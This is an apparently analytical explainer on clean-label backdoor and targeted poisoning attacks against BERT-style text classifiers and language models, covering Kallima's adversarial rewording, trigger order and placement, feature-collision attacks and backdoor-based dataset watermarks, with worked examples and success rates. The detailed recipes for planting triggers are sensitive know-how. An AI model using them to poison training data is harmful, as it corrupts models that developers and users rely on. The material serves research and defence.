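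The search can replace a word or insert a new one. It looks for changes that lower the probability a surrogate model assigns to the correct class, and it ends when the predicted class changes or it runs out of steps. The owner then adds the trigger. Insertion lets the search weaken a short review without removing the words that carry its meaning. It also changes the text's length, so the number of differing positions no longer measures the size of the change.

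If the search runs out of steps before a text's predicted class changes, the text stays on the correct side of the surrogate's boundary. Unless the owner discards such texts, the marked set contains both texts that have crossed the boundary and texts that are only harder to classify.

Tang and colleagues marked 1% or 5% of the target class and found that even 1%, which is 0.5% of a balanced two-class training set, was enough to leave a traceable watermark. The marked texts had little effect on accuracy in the original task. When they added the trigger without rewording the texts, they found the watermark "essentially ineffective". They give no figures for this comparison, so it supports the redundancy explanation but doesn't show how much the rewording contributes.

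### Testing a suspected model

To test a model, the owner takes texts from outside the target class and records the probability the model gives the target class, without and then with the trigger. Tang and colleagues compare the pairs with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size and checks whether the rises outweigh the falls by more than chance would explain. If the trigger had no effect, a rise and a fall would be equally likely for each text, and the chance that all ten texts in a set of ten would show a rise would be 1/2^10, or about 0.1%.

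This test can detect a much weaker backdoor than an attacker would need. Suppose the trigger raises the probability of "positive" from 0.02 to 0.10 in every negative review. The classifier still labels every review negative, so the attack success rate is zero, but the test would detect the change from a handful of texts. So a watermark that works with 1% of the target class marked is not evidence that an attack would work at the same poisoning rate.

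The choice of trigger matters for the same reason. A positive phrase would raise the probability of "positive" in any sentiment classifier, including one that wasn't trained on the dataset. The owner needs to use a neutral trigger or require a larger rise than a model like that would show.

The owner does not know what kind of model somebody else will train, so the watermark also has to work on models other than the surrogate. Tang and colleagues used BERT as the surrogate for their search, marked 10% of the target class and trained two other models on the result. The trigger succeeded on 99.8% of attempts with DistilBERT and 76.8% with RoBERTa. DistilBERT is a smaller model trained to imitate BERT, so its boundary probably lies close to BERT's. RoBERTa has much the same design but was trained on more text with a different procedure, so its result is the better guide to how well the watermark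 works when the owner guesses the wrong model.

### Watermarks for language models

Tang and colleagues' watermark depends on a set of classes, which a language model trained to predict the next word does not have. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) pursues the same aim during pre-training, when a language model learns from a large body of general text. The data owner invents a secret prompt and a secret response, each a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) that would not occur naturally. A model trained on the owner's data should produce the response when it receives the prompt.

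The secret itself never appears in the data. The search instead looks for texts that would change the model's weights in the same direction as training on the secret would. If g_s is the change in the weights that the secret calls for and g_p is the change from a candidate text, the search maximises the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(g_s, g_p)

A cosine of 1 would mean that training on the candidate text pushes the weights in exactly the same direction as training on the secret. This search chooses text directly for its effect on the weights, whereas the word-swap methods make texts hard to classify so that the victim model learns during training that the trigger is useful.

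Bouaziz and colleagues trained models with up to 1.4 billion parameters from scratch. Poisoned tokens made up less than 0.005% of the training data, and the models did about as well on standard tests as clean ones. To check whether a model was trained on the data, the data's owner gives it the secret prompt and checks whether each token of the response is among the model's 20 most likely next tokens. The response tokens are chosen at random from a vocabulary of 49,136, so if the model never saw the data, each has only a 1 in 2,457 chance of being among the 20. Several matches are therefore very strong evidence that the model saw the data. In one test on the largest model, the probability of getting so many matches by chance was below 10^−55.

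The method needs the model's top predictions but not their exact probabilities, so it works with some commercial services. The owner still has to know the model's architecture and how it divides text into tokens.

### Is it the crossing, or only the difficulty?

A search that ends when the predicted class changes makes a text harder to classify and also puts it on the wrong side of the surrogate's boundary. Gupta and Krishna compared such texts with unaltered ones, so their experiment shows the combined effect of both changes. To separate the two effects, they would have needed a third set of texts with word swaps that stopped short of the boundary.

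The toy calculation gives no reason to expect a special effect at the boundary itself. For the trigger to reach a weight of 3, it needs 22.9 units of training if the poisoned reviews have a 0.51 probability of the target label without it, and 21.3 units if that probability is 0.49. The trigger's weight grows at almost the same rate in both cases, even though the predicted class differs.

Experiments that put the trigger on difficult examples, without rewording them, also suggest that difficulty strengthens a backdoor. *Wicked Oddities* (2024) found that triggers worked better on naturally hard images than on random ones. *Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries* (You, Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2023) ranked poisoned texts by how strongly a clean model associated them with the target class, and used those with the weakest association first. On SST-2, with poison equal to 1% of the whole training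 set, this raised the success rate of an inserted trigger sentence from 19.2% to 86.1%.

The same selection hardly helped a rare-word trigger, the kind that Gupta and Krishna used, raising its success rate from 6.9% to 9.0%. An unpoisoned model in this experiment misclassified 7.0% of ordinary test reviews, so the 6.9% probably reflects no backdoor at all. At this poisoning rate there were only about 69 poisoned texts, far fewer than the hundreds that Gupta and Krishna needed. Selection can use only texts that are already difficult, and a dataset may not contain enough of them, whereas a search can make easy texts difficult.

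Kirci and Gursoy (2025), in *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*, come closest to comparing the two sides of the boundary. They poisoned 2% of the whole training set and used a surrogate to decide which unaltered texts would carry the trigger. Averaged over 48 combinations of model, dataset and trigger, the success rates were:

| Texts that carry the trigger | Average success rate |
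|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 42.2% |
| Nearest the boundary, on the correct side | 55.2% |
| Nearest the boundary, on the wrong side | 53.1% |
| Lowest probability for the correct class | 67.7% |

Attack success did not jump at the boundary, and it was highest for the texts that the surrogate got most confidently wrong. However, several runs failed, most of them involving RoBERTa, with the victim apparently assigning every text to one class. Leaving RoBERTa out changes the two middle figures to 62.8% and 60.0%, which are still close together. Some of the texts with the lowest probability may also be mislabeled in the original dataset, which would give the attacker the effect of a little label flipping without changing any labels.

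The strength of a backdoor also depends on what makes an example difficult to classify. Turner and colleagues added random noise to images before inserting the trigger. A little noise strengthened the backdoor, but a lot of noise weakened it, even though very noisy images are harder to classify. They explain that heavy noise removes the image's features, so the network can learn to use the trigger when no other features are available. This is little help on a clear test image, which has many features from another class. An adversarial change adds features of the wrong class, so the trigger has to override them during training, as it will in the attack.

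If this carries over to text, replacing the praise in a positive review with words that the classifier connects with criticism should plant a stronger backdoor than only removing the praise. A search that pushes the review across the boundary makes this kind of replacement, and one that pushes it only partway would do so to a lesser degree.

The transfer results also count against the idea that a poisoned text must cross the victim model's boundary to strengthen the backdoor. Gupta and Krishna's texts crossed RoBERTa's boundary, but the victim was BERT. In the transfer tests described earlier, most texts altered to fool one model did not fool another. If the same was true here, most of the poisoned texts never crossed BERT's boundary, yet the attack still needed far fewer texts than the plain version. But those tests used other texts and other pairs of models, so the share that crossed BERT's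 boundary may have been quite different.

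## Does the altered text have to cross the boundary?

The altered text probably doesn't have to cross the boundary. In Kallima, the backdoor attack that Chen and colleagues published in 2022, the search stops once the surrogates' confidence in the correct class falls by a set amount, even if they still classify the text correctly. Poison made this way worked almost as well as label flipping. But some of the texts did cross the boundary, and Chen and colleagues don't report how many, so we can't tell from their results how much crossing it helps.

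### Four rules for ending a search

Most searches end at the first change of class, often just past the boundary. Song and Shmatikov instead searched until the classifier's confidence in the correct class fell below a set value. In one review, changing six of 43 words lowered that confidence from 0.91 to 0.07. Kallima requires the confidence to fall by a set amount rather than below a set value. Gan and colleagues want to move a text close to one chosen sentence. They run their search for a fixed number of rounds and never check the predicted class.

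The table assumes two classes and a text whose correct class starts at a probability of 0.99.

| Stopping rule | Used by | Final probability of the correct class | Number of words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First change of class | Alzantot and colleagues, Gupta and Krishna | Below 0.50, often only just | Rises with the surrogate's initial confidence |
| Confidence below a set value, such as 0.1 | Song and Shmatikov | Below 0.10 | Usually the most, because every text must go well past the boundary |
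| Set fall in confidence, such as 0.2 | Chen and colleagues | Below 0.79 | Usually the fewest for a text like this one |
| Fixed number of rounds | Gan and colleagues | Anywhere | Depends on how many swaps the rounds can add or combine |

Requiring a set fall in probability can be stricter than requiring a change of class. With a required fall of 0.2, a review that starts at 0.65 must drop below 0.45, even though its class changes once it drops below 0.5. With a required fall of 0.3, every text that starts below 0.8 has to cross the boundary. At 0.5, the highest value Kallima allows, every text in a two-class task has to cross it.

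An attack can push a text well past the boundary with few extra queries. In *ADDMU*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2022) ran the same attacks against BERT under two rules, stopping either when the predicted class first changed or when the wrong class reached a probability of at least 0.9. On SST-2, TextFooler succeeded on 95.1% of texts with the first rule and 94.8% with the stricter one, while the average number of queries rose from 95 to 108. The success rate of BAE, which takes its candidate words from BERT, fell further, from 58.9% to 52.2%.

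The printed examples give an idea of how many extra words have to be swapped. In a news story about video game awards, the classifier gave the wrong class 57% after one swap and 90% after a different single swap. In a story about the technology company Cisco, it took one swap to reach 63% but three to reach 95%, and one of the three changed "five years" to "five decades". On average, though, readers rated the two versions of SST-2 texts almost equally faithful to the original meaning, at 3.96 and 3.90 out of 5.

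### How Kallima rewords a text

Chen and colleagues presented Kallima at ESORICS, a European conference on computer security. The attack first trains several surrogates with different designs. It then takes texts from the target class and processes each one as follows:

1. If the surrogates already misclassify the text, the attack leaves its wording alone.
2. Like BERT-ATTACK, it masks each word in turn, but it averages the fall in the correct class's probability over the k surrogates:

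   importance of word w = (1/k) × Σᵢ [pᵢ(x) − pᵢ(x with w masked)]

Here pᵢ(x) is the probability that surrogate i gives the correct class. The attack sorts the words by importance and drops common ones such as "to" and "in". For each remaining word, BERT predicts replacements from the rest of the sentence. The attack discards predictions with a probability below 0.05, then those whose BERT vectors have a cosine similarity below 0.70 with the original word's. It can also alter a word's characters. Starting with the most important word, the attack tries each candidate and stops at the first one that brings the total fall in probability above a threshold, λ. If none does, it keeps the candidate with the largest fall and moves on to the next word. If it still hasn't passed λ after about half of the words, it stops and returns the text with the changes made so far.

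The similarity filter in step 3 is meant to remove antonyms, among other things, but it may miss some because BERT doesn't reliably distinguish them from synonyms.

The attack adds the trigger last and puts the reworded copies into the training set beside the clean originals. The poison can therefore include texts that the surrogates misclassified from the start, texts that crossed the boundary, texts that only moved closer to it, and texts that hit the cap before reaching λ.

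### The strict problem and the relaxed one

Chen and colleagues state the goal as an optimisation problem. An ordinary adversarial attack looks for the version x′ that differs least from the original x while every surrogate gets it wrong:

minimise ‖x′ − x‖ such that argmax fᵢ(x′) ≠ y for every i

Here fᵢ(x′) is surrogate i's list of class probabilities, argmax picks the most probable class, and y is the correct class. Kallima keeps the same objective but replaces the condition:

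minimise ‖x′ − x‖ such that pᵢ(x) − pᵢ(x′) > λ for every i, with 0 < λ ≤ 0.5

The word-by-word search doesn't guarantee the smallest change in either case. Kallima's printed algorithm also doesn't specify whether each of several surrogates must show the fall or only their average. Requiring it of each would take at least as many swaps as requiring it of the average.

The paper works through an AG's News text labelled "World": "researchers have identified more genetic mutations that appear to be linked with cot death". The starting probability is 0.9946 and λ is 0.2, so the search has to get below 0.7946. The most important words are "cot" (0.0336), "mutations" (0.0149) and "identified" (0.0133). The best substitute for "cot" is "sleep", but it only lowers the probability to 0.9117. Replacing "mutations" with "mutants" then lowers it to 0.6966, and the search stops with a total fall of 0.298.

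The predicted class is still "World" after two of the 14 words have changed. The other three classes share the remaining 0.3034 of the probability, so none of them can have a higher probability than "World".

The text has still moved most of the way to the boundary. The previous section's formula gives the amount of training a trigger needs to reach a weight of 3. Treating "World" against everything else as a two-class task gives the following figures, where the last row is a hypothetical text just past the boundary:

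| Version | Probability of "World" | Push on the trigger's weight | Training needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9946 | 0.0054 | 3,518 |
| cot → sleep | 0.9117 | 0.0883 | 200 |
| mutations → mutants as well | 0.6966 | 0.3034 | 47 |
| Just past the boundary | 0.49 | 0.51 | 21 |

The two swaps cut the training needed by a factor of 75, and crossing the boundary would cut it by a further factor of just over two. So for a text that the surrogate is very sure of, most of the reduction comes before the text crosses the boundary.

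The example also shows that masking poorly predicts the effect of a swap. Masking "mutations" in the original text lowered the probability by 0.0149, but replacing the word after the first swap lowered the probability by 0.2151. Masking only removes evidence for "World", whereas a substitute can add evidence for another class. The first swap may also have made the text more sensitive to further changes.

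### How much stronger the backdoor becomes

On SST-2, Chen and colleagues poisoned 10% of the target class, or 5% of the whole training set, which is about 346 texts. They tried four triggers against BERT:

| Trigger | Plain clean-label poison | Kallima | Label flipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| One changed character | 54.41% | 82.64% | 87.72% |
| One rare word | 56.21% | 98.79% | 100% |
| Translation into Chinese and back | 66.72% | 80.02% | 81.03% |
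| The sentence "I watch this movie" | 95.33% | 100% | 100% |

BERT's clean accuracy stayed within a percentage point of the unpoisoned model's.

The gains were smaller where plain poison already worked. On the offensive-language tweets of OLID, with 5% of the target class poisoned, the success rate of the rare-word trigger rose from 87.41% to 99.77%. On AG's News, with 10% of the target class (2.5% of the whole set) poisoned, it rose from 91.72% to 99.87%, though each text there carried three rare words. Back-translation gained much more on AG's News, rising from 32.83% to 71.58%. The changed-character trigger reached only 63.27%, and both it and back-translation needed about 32% of the target class poisoned to exceed 90%.

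The size of the gain depends on how weak the plain attack is, which varies between papers. On the same version of SST-2, Kirci and Gursoy poisoned only 2% of the whole training set, choosing texts at random and not rewording them, and their rare-word attack on BERT succeeded 93.1% of the time. They used a list of five rare words and may have inserted several into each text. An attacker might therefore get much of Kallima's improvement on SST-2 just by using a stronger trigger, though the text would look odder.

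### Larger falls work better and read worse

Chen and colleagues also varied λ on SST-2. Larger values gave higher success rates, and the attack was effective from about 0.3 upwards. Larger values also made the texts less fluent, as measured by perplexity. Across their experiments, Kallima's poison had an average perplexity 12.74 higher than plain poison with the same triggers.

The good results at λ = 0.3 suggest that approaching the boundary is enough. At this setting, a text that the surrogates classify with 0.99 confidence can stop at 0.68, still well on the correct side. If only texts past the boundary helped, λ = 0.3 should do little for texts that start with such high confidence.

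A single swap can push a text past the boundary. One of the paper's examples turns "Campanella gets the tone just right" into "Campanona gets the hue just correct", which the model classifies as negative. As λ rises, more texts cross the boundary and the others move closer to it, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. The number of swaps presumably rises too. A comparison with the same number of random swaps would show whether the fall in confidence matters or whether any change in wording would have the same effect.

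How far an altered text goes past the boundary may also affect what a model learns from it. Yin and colleagues added altered SST-2 texts with correct labels and no trigger to BERT's training data. An attack aiming for 0.9 succeeded on 82.3% of texts after training on texts that had only just changed class, and on 77.1% after training on texts that had reached 0.9. An attack that stopped at the first change of class succeeded on 87.2% after the first kind of training and 90.2% after the second, so the texts that went further gave better protection against only one of the two attacks.

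### Trigger order and position

Chen and colleagues tested whether it matters if the attack inserts the trigger before or after the search:

| Trigger | Rewording first | Trigger first |
|---|---|---|
| One changed character | 82.64% | 69.51% |
| One rare word | 98.79% | 93.41% |
| Back-translation | 80.02% | 79.16% |
| Inserted sentence | 100% | 99.95% |

When the trigger was added before the word search, the search destroyed 17.57% of the rare words and 13.23% of the changed characters. It also altered 46.89% of the inserted sentences, but that hardly mattered because the sentence trigger needs very little poison. Even in this worse order, rewording helped every trigger.

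A trigger can also undo the word swaps. Back-translation rewrites the whole text, including the swapped words, but 81% of the texts still met the required fall in confidence afterwards.

Success also depends on the trigger's position. With Kallima, a rare word succeeded 99.78% of the time at the start of the text and 87.80% at the end. When the trigger was a changed character at the end, Kallima raised success only from 55.66% to 56.59%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the search is more likely to alter the last word. Changing a character in a swapped word could cancel the swap's effect, but the paper doesn't test this.

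### Whose boundary matters?

Chen and colleagues tested how well the poison transfers between models by generating it with BERT, ALBERT, DistilBERT or all three together, then training each of the three as the victim. Poison generated with all three transferred best. But the three always included the victim's own architecture, so this result doesn't show how well Kallima works against an architecture the attacker left out.

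Kirci and Gursoy provide a broader test, though they chose existing texts rather than rewording them. Each surrogate picked the texts to which it gave the lowest probability for the correct class, and the attack added a trigger sentence. With BERT as the victim on IMDB, the success rates were:

| Surrogate that chose the texts | Success against BERT |
|---|---|
| LSTM | 44.0% |
| BERT | 62.0% |
| DistilBERT | 72.3% |
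| RoBERTa | 84.7% |

The results don't suggest that the attacker needs to match the victim's boundary exactly. Two other surrogate designs beat BERT, whose boundary is probably the closest match. BERT should have done best if the poison had to lie on the wrong side of the victim's boundary. Some of these differences may be chance, because success rates in this study vary widely between similar settings. The LSTM's weak result suggests, though, that the same kinds of text should at least be difficult for both the surrogate and the victim.

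### Does the probability argument hold?

Chen and colleagues explain Kallima with a short argument. They assume that a perfect model treats the text x and the trigger τ as independent pieces of evidence, so that

P(y | x, τ) ∝ P(y | x) × P(y | τ)

They use ∝ loosely to mean that the two sides rise together. After training, the model is nearly certain of the label of every poisoned text, reworded or not. Rewording lowers P(y | x), so P(y | τ) must be higher to compensate.

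The exact version of this calculation uses odds, p/(1 − p). With two equally common classes and independent evidence, the combined odds are the text's odds times the trigger's odds. If training has to bring a poisoned text to 0.99, the combined odds must reach 99. The original news text already has odds of 184, so the trigger needn't contribute anything. The reworded text has odds of 2.3, so the trigger must supply odds of 43, or a probability of 0.977. For a text at 0.49, just past the boundary, the trigger would need a probability of 0.990. The requirement rises smoothly as the text's probability falls, with no jump at 0.5.

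But independence can't explain why the model would learn a stronger trigger. A naive Bayes classifier assumes that words are independent within each class, and it estimates each word's association with a class by counting. The trigger appears in the same number of texts whether or not the attacker rewords them, and all of those texts carry the target label, so rewording them wouldn't strengthen the association the classifier learns.

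Kallima works only if the model learns its features jointly, so that the wording and the trigger compete, as in the gradient starvation described in the previous section. The simplified network in *Gradient Starvation* can learn features separately when each appears in only one training example, but a poisoned review contains both praise and a trigger.

The same paper's method, spectral decoupling, could be used to test this explanation. It replaces the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large output scores, which in theory stops features from competing. If competition explains Kallima's success, training a victim model this way should narrow the gap between plain and reworded poison, but Chen and colleagues didn't try it.

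Their argument also assumes that the fall in confidence exists from the start of training, but the attack measures it on surrogates that have already been trained. A new victim's classification layer has not yet been trained on sentiment, so the gap can open only as the victim learns from clean texts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the gap may later narrow as the victim adapts to the substitute words, but argue that any remaining gap still helps the trigger.

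As evidence, they compare how much each word contributes to the prediction for the "cot death" text in two backdoored models. The trigger "bb" contributes far more than any other word in the Kallima model but barely stands out in the model trained on plain poison. This is what the explanation predicts, but the comparison covers only one sentence.

### The comparison that is missing

Kirci and Gursoy's overall averages for the two sides of the boundary were nearly equal, but the side with the higher average differed between datasets. These averages cover BERT, DistilBERT and the LSTM, and exclude RoBERTa because of its failed runs. HateSpeech is a collection of comments labelled hateful or clean.

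| Dataset | Nearest the boundary, correct side | Nearest the boundary, wrong side |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 69.2% | 79.8% |
| SST-2 | 67.8% | 52.3% |
| HateSpeech | 51.4% | 47.9% |

If crossing the boundary helped in itself, texts on the wrong side should work better on all three datasets, but they do so only on IMDB. On SST-2, the reason may be a shortage of such texts. A 2% poisoning rate requires 138 texts there, and a surrogate misclassifies few of the texts it was trained on. The paper doesn't report how many misclassified texts were available.

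A direct test would save every version of each text during the search, then train one model on the last versions before the surrogate's prediction changes and another on the first versions after. Both poison sets would use the same original texts, trigger and poisoning rate, and each pair of versions would differ by one word swap. One swap can change the surrogate's score a lot, so the test should use only pairs that stay close to the boundary, for example with scores of 0.55 and 0.45. It would also need several training runs per set, and a clean copy of the victim model to check which texts cross that model's boundary too. The toy calculation predicts almost no difference between the two models.

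## How can a genetic search make a model misread one chosen sentence?

Gan and colleagues use their genetic search to target one test sentence instead of a change of class. Suppose an attacker wants a sentiment classifier to label one negative review as positive. The attacker takes positive reviews, swaps words until their BERT vectors lie close to the negative review's vector, and adds the altered texts to the training set, still correctly labeled as positive. A model that learns to call those texts positive will probably call the negative review positive too.

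### Poisoning by closeness

The method comes from image research, where it is known as feature collision. Shafahi and colleagues start from a base image b, which belongs to the class they want the network to output. They look for a poison image p that minimises

‖f(p) − f(t)‖² + β · ‖p − b‖²

Here t is the chosen test image and f gives the vector the network computes just before its last layer. Minimising the distance between f(p) and f(t) brings the poison's vector close to the chosen image's. The β term keeps the poison's pixels close to those of the base image, so people still give it the base image's label.

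A simple case shows why closeness matters. Suppose the vectors are fixed and only the last layer learns, with a score of z = w·h + c for a text with vector h. Training on a poisoned text with vector h_p changes the weights w by a multiple of h_p. As in the toy classifier, the size of the step depends on the gap between the correct answer and the prediction. Leaving aside the constant c, the same step changes the score of the chosen sentence, with vector h_t, in proportion to

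h_p · h_t = ½ (‖h_p‖² + ‖h_t‖² − ‖h_p − h_t‖²)

For vectors of a given length, the closer the poisoned text is to the chosen sentence, the more of the push on the poisoned text also reaches that sentence. The push is strong at first because the poisoned text is labelled positive but lies among negative reviews, so the model initially gives "positive" a low probability. Clean negative reviews near the chosen sentence push the other way, weakly while the model classifies them with confidence and harder as the boundary moves towards them.

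*Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2019) gives a condition for the attack to succeed. If the trained model gives the poison the label the attacker wants, and the chosen input is closer to the poison than the decision boundary is, then the chosen input is on the same side of the boundary as the poison and gets the same label.

With fixed vectors, a single poisoned image can be enough to make a model misclassify a chosen image. Shafahi and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a public image network to tell dogs from fish. Their attack succeeded on all 1,099 test images they tried, using one poisoned image for each. The decision boundary turned by 23 degrees on average, while accuracy on other images fell by only 0.2 percentage points. The task made the attack easier because the last layer had 2,048 weights and only 1,801 training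 images, so it could fit almost any set of labels.

### What the text search minimises

Gan and colleagues state the problem for text as

minimise ‖BERT(x′) − BERT(x_t)‖² such that Sim(x′, x) ≥ δ and PPL(x′) ≤ ε

where x_t is the chosen sentence, x is a base sentence from the target class and x′ is its altered version. BERT(·) is the vector for a whole sentence, taken from a model that the attacker has already trained on the clean training set. Sim measures similarity in meaning, and its lower limit δ is there to keep the label correct. PPL is perplexity, and its upper limit ε is there to keep the text fluent.

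The surrogate will usually classify an altered text as negative if it is very close to a negative review, so a successful search tends to produce adversarial examples without checking for them.

The printed algorithm has no step that enforces δ or ε, and the paper's list of settings gives no values for them. The substitutions may preserve the meaning mainly because they come from the list of candidate words.

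### The algorithm

The attack has six steps:

1. It measures the distance from the chosen sentence to the training sentences and keeps the 300 nearest ones that belong to the target class. These are the base sentences, and the remaining steps run separately for each.
2. It masks each word of the base sentence in turn and computes S = (distance of the full sentence) − (distance with the word masked). A softmax turns these values into probabilities, so a word is more likely to be drawn if hiding it brings the sentence closer to the chosen one.
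3. It draws a word, masks it and takes BERT's 60 most probable words for the gap. Counter-fitted word vectors remove antonyms. The attack keeps the candidate that brings the sentence closest to the chosen one.
4. It repeats step 3 on the original base sentence until it has a population of N versions, each with one changed word.
5. In each of M rounds, it measures every version's distance and records the closest version found so far. It then builds N new versions by crossover, taking the word at each position at random from one of two parents.
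6. After the last round, it returns the closest version it has recorded.

Because the original word is masked, a candidate replacement may not be a synonym. In the paper's opening illustration, somebody who gets excited watching a tennis match becomes somebody who gets thrilled seeing a football match, which keeps the sentiment but changes the sport.

In the paper's description, the attack ends by choosing the single closest text from the 300 results, but the experiments add dozens of texts per chosen sentence. These are presumably the closest few dozen, though the paper doesn't give the selection rule.

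### What changes from the standard genetic search

The overall plan follows the genetic algorithm of Alzantot and colleagues, but the details differ:

| | Alzantot and colleagues | Gan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness | Probability of the wrong class | Closeness to the chosen sentence |
| Choice of word | Favours words with many near-synonyms | Favours words whose masking reduces the distance |
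| Candidates per word | Eight, cut to four by a language model | 60, minus antonyms |
| Mutation | One further swap in every child | None after the starting population |
| End of search | First change of class, or 20 generations | Fixed number of rounds |
| Limit on changed words | 20% or 25% | None |

Leaving out mutation severely restricts the search, because every swap in the final text must already be present in the starting population. Step 3 also always picks the same replacement for a given position, because it starts from the unaltered base sentence each time. Each position therefore has only two possible words, the original and one substitute. If the starting population contains swaps at ten positions, crossover can produce at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different texts, whereas a 34-word sentence with 60 candidate replacements per word has about 5 × 10⁶⁰ possible versions.

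An attacker could check all 1,024 texts without a genetic algorithm. The restriction also prevents the search from replacing a substitute once it is chosen. The word that works best as the only change may not work best once six other words have changed, and later mutation could correct this.

Since crossover alone doesn't raise the average number of changed words, the number can grow here only through the selection of parents.

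### A selection formula that seems to be reversed

The printed algorithm gives each version a chance of becoming a parent equal to the softmax of the distances:

Q = softmax(f₁, f₂, …, f_N)

where f is a version's distance from the chosen sentence. But softmax gives the highest probability to the largest number, so this formula favours the versions that are farthest away. The accompanying text describes the opposite, with closer sentences having a higher chance. Putting a minus sign in front of each distance would make the formula agree with the text. For three versions at invented distances of 100, 101 and 105, the two formulas give:

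| Distance | Chance as printed | Chance with minus signs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.7% | 72.7% |
| 101 | 1.8% | 26.8% |
| 105 | 97.6% | 0.5% |

The paper is more likely to have left out a minus sign than the program is to contain an error. If the program selected against closeness, useful swaps would tend to disappear from the population, and the search could hardly have produced the large falls in distance that Gan and colleagues report.

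Even with the sign changed, softmax exaggerates differences between large numbers. A version that is 20 units closer than another would be drawn about 485 million times as often, so both parents of nearly every child would be the same version, and the child would be a copy of it. Step 2 has the same problem. If hiding one word reduces the distance by 10 units more than hiding any other, the attack draws that word almost every time, and nearly all of the starting population has the same single swap. The published examples combine several swaps, so the program probably scales the distances first or differs from the printed formulas in some other way. Gan and colleagues have released their code, which anyone repeating the attack should follow instead of the formulas.

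### A review of a romantic comedy

One of the published examples from SST-2 starts from a positive sentence about the film *Kissing Jessica Stein*. The reviewer credits the film with bringing new life to romantic comedies after too many imitations of *Sleepless in Seattle*. The search made these swaps:

- freshness → sexiness
- spirit → soul
- comedy → sitcom
- genre → category
- been → proven
- seek → try
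- Seattle → Vancouver

The attack changed seven of the 34 words, a perturbation rate of 20.6%. Alzantot and colleagues capped changes to film reviews at 20%, which would have allowed only six here. The search starts from versions with one swap each, and crossover can at most double the number of swaps per round, so reaching seven takes at least three rounds.

The altered sentence is still positive, but it isn't quite grammatical. The genre that "has been held hostage" in the original becomes a category that "has proven held hostage". Gan and colleagues argue that the results must be grammatical because every word comes from the candidate list for its position. But the list only contains words that BERT rates as likely there, which doesn't guarantee grammar, and BERT predicted each one with the rest of the original sentence in place, not with the other substitutions.

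The swaps reduced the review's distance from the chosen sentence from 284.5 to 17.8, which is closer than the nearest clean training sentence, at 19.7. The paper's objective uses squared distances. If the published figures do too, the straight-line distance fell from 16.9 to 4.2, compared with 4.4 for the nearest clean sentence. If both vectors had a squared length of 300, an invented figure, the formula for h_p · h_t implies that about 53% of the training push on the unaltered review would carry over to the chosen sentence, compared with 97% for the altered review.

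If the nearest clean sentence, at a distance of 19.7, was a negative review, a single poisoned text at 17.8 may have little effect against it. Several dozen poisoned texts at a similar distance could outweigh the few clean reviews that close.

The other SST-2 example took two swaps in 17 words. Replacing "funniest" with "classiest" and "depressing" with "uninspiring" reduced the distance to the chosen sentence from 212.3 to 101.6. That is still far, but the nearest clean training sentence was even farther away, at 157.1. A chosen sentence with no close neighbours is probably an easier target, because there is less clean text nearby to keep the boundary from moving. When Shafahi and colleagues attacked 50 airplane pictures that their network had classified with the least confidence, they succeeded on 70%, compared with 53% of randomly chosen ones.

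One of the examples from the offensive-language tweets contains an error. It gives a distance of 26.5 for the base sentence and 29.8 for the closest training sentence, but the base sentence is itself a training sentence, so its distance can't be less than 29.8.

### How often the attack works

Gan and colleagues ran 300 attempts per setting. The target classes were "positive" for SST-2, "not offensive" for OLID and "World" for AG's News.

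| Dataset | Victim | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy, poisoned | Clean accuracy, unpoisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | BERT-Base | 98.0% | 89.7% | 92.3% |
| SST-2 | BERT-Large | 99.1% | 90.8% | 93.1% |
| OLID | BERT-Base | 99.0% | 83.1% | 84.1% |
| OLID | BERT-Large | 100% | 82.5% | 83.8% |
| AG's News | BERT-Base | 92.8% | 92.5% | 93.6% |
| AG's News | BERT-Large | 96.7% | 90.1% | 93.5% |

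On SST-2, about 40 poisoned texts were enough for a success rate near 100%. That is 0.6% of the training set, or a little over 1% of the target class. These texts affect only one sentence. Gupta and Krishna's backdoor needed hundreds of texts on the same task, but it worked on any review with the trigger.

The attack needed more poison on AG's News, about 0.3% of the whole training set according to the paper. That is roughly 300 texts, or about as many as there are base sentences. Gan and colleagues suggest that the larger training set and the four classes make the attack harder. A larger set also tends to put more clean text near any chosen sentence, which would have the same effect.

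The attack targets one sentence but also lowers the model's accuracy on others. On SST-2, the poisoned BERT-Base model's accuracy was 2.6 percentage points lower than the unpoisoned model's. The test set has about 1,800 sentences, so the poisoned model got roughly 47 more of them wrong. With BERT-Large on AG's News, the loss was 3.4 points. A developer with a reliable estimate of the expected accuracy might notice a loss of that size.

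The paper doesn't report how many of the chosen sentences an unpoisoned model would misclassify. If the experimenters didn't exclude those sentences, part of the success rate isn't due to the attack. On OLID, an unpoisoned model misclassifies about 16% of ordinary test texts. The paper also doesn't test the effect of adding extra copies of the unaltered base sentences. These sentences are already in the training set, but 40 more copies of the nearest ones would also pull the boundary towards the chosen sentence, so it isn't clear how much the word swaps contribute.

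### The victim's language model is frozen

In these experiments, the victim trains only the classification layer on the poisoned data and keeps BERT's weights frozen. The paper doesn't specify whether BERT had already been trained on the clean data, but a clean accuracy of 89.7% on SST-2, close to the unpoisoned model's, suggests that it had. If so, the victim's BERT produces the same vectors for the poisoned sentences as the attacker's model did during the search, or nearly the same.

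The experimenters also tuned the victim's learning rate on each dataset to get a high attack success rate while limiting the loss of accuracy. A real attacker cannot set that rate, so the success rates in the table are closer to a best case than to what an attacker should expect.

Developers who train BERT for a task usually update all of its layers, and Shafahi and colleagues found that this changes the outcome on images. When they trained every layer, the network's representation of a single poisoned frog image moved from beside an airplane back among the frogs, while the airplane stayed where it was and the decision boundary barely moved. Training had corrected the weakness in the early layers that made the frog resemble an airplane. A poisoned BERT classifier could similarly learn to treat "sexiness" and "soul" as praise in a film review, which would return the altered text to the positive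 reviews and leave the chosen sentence among the negative ones.

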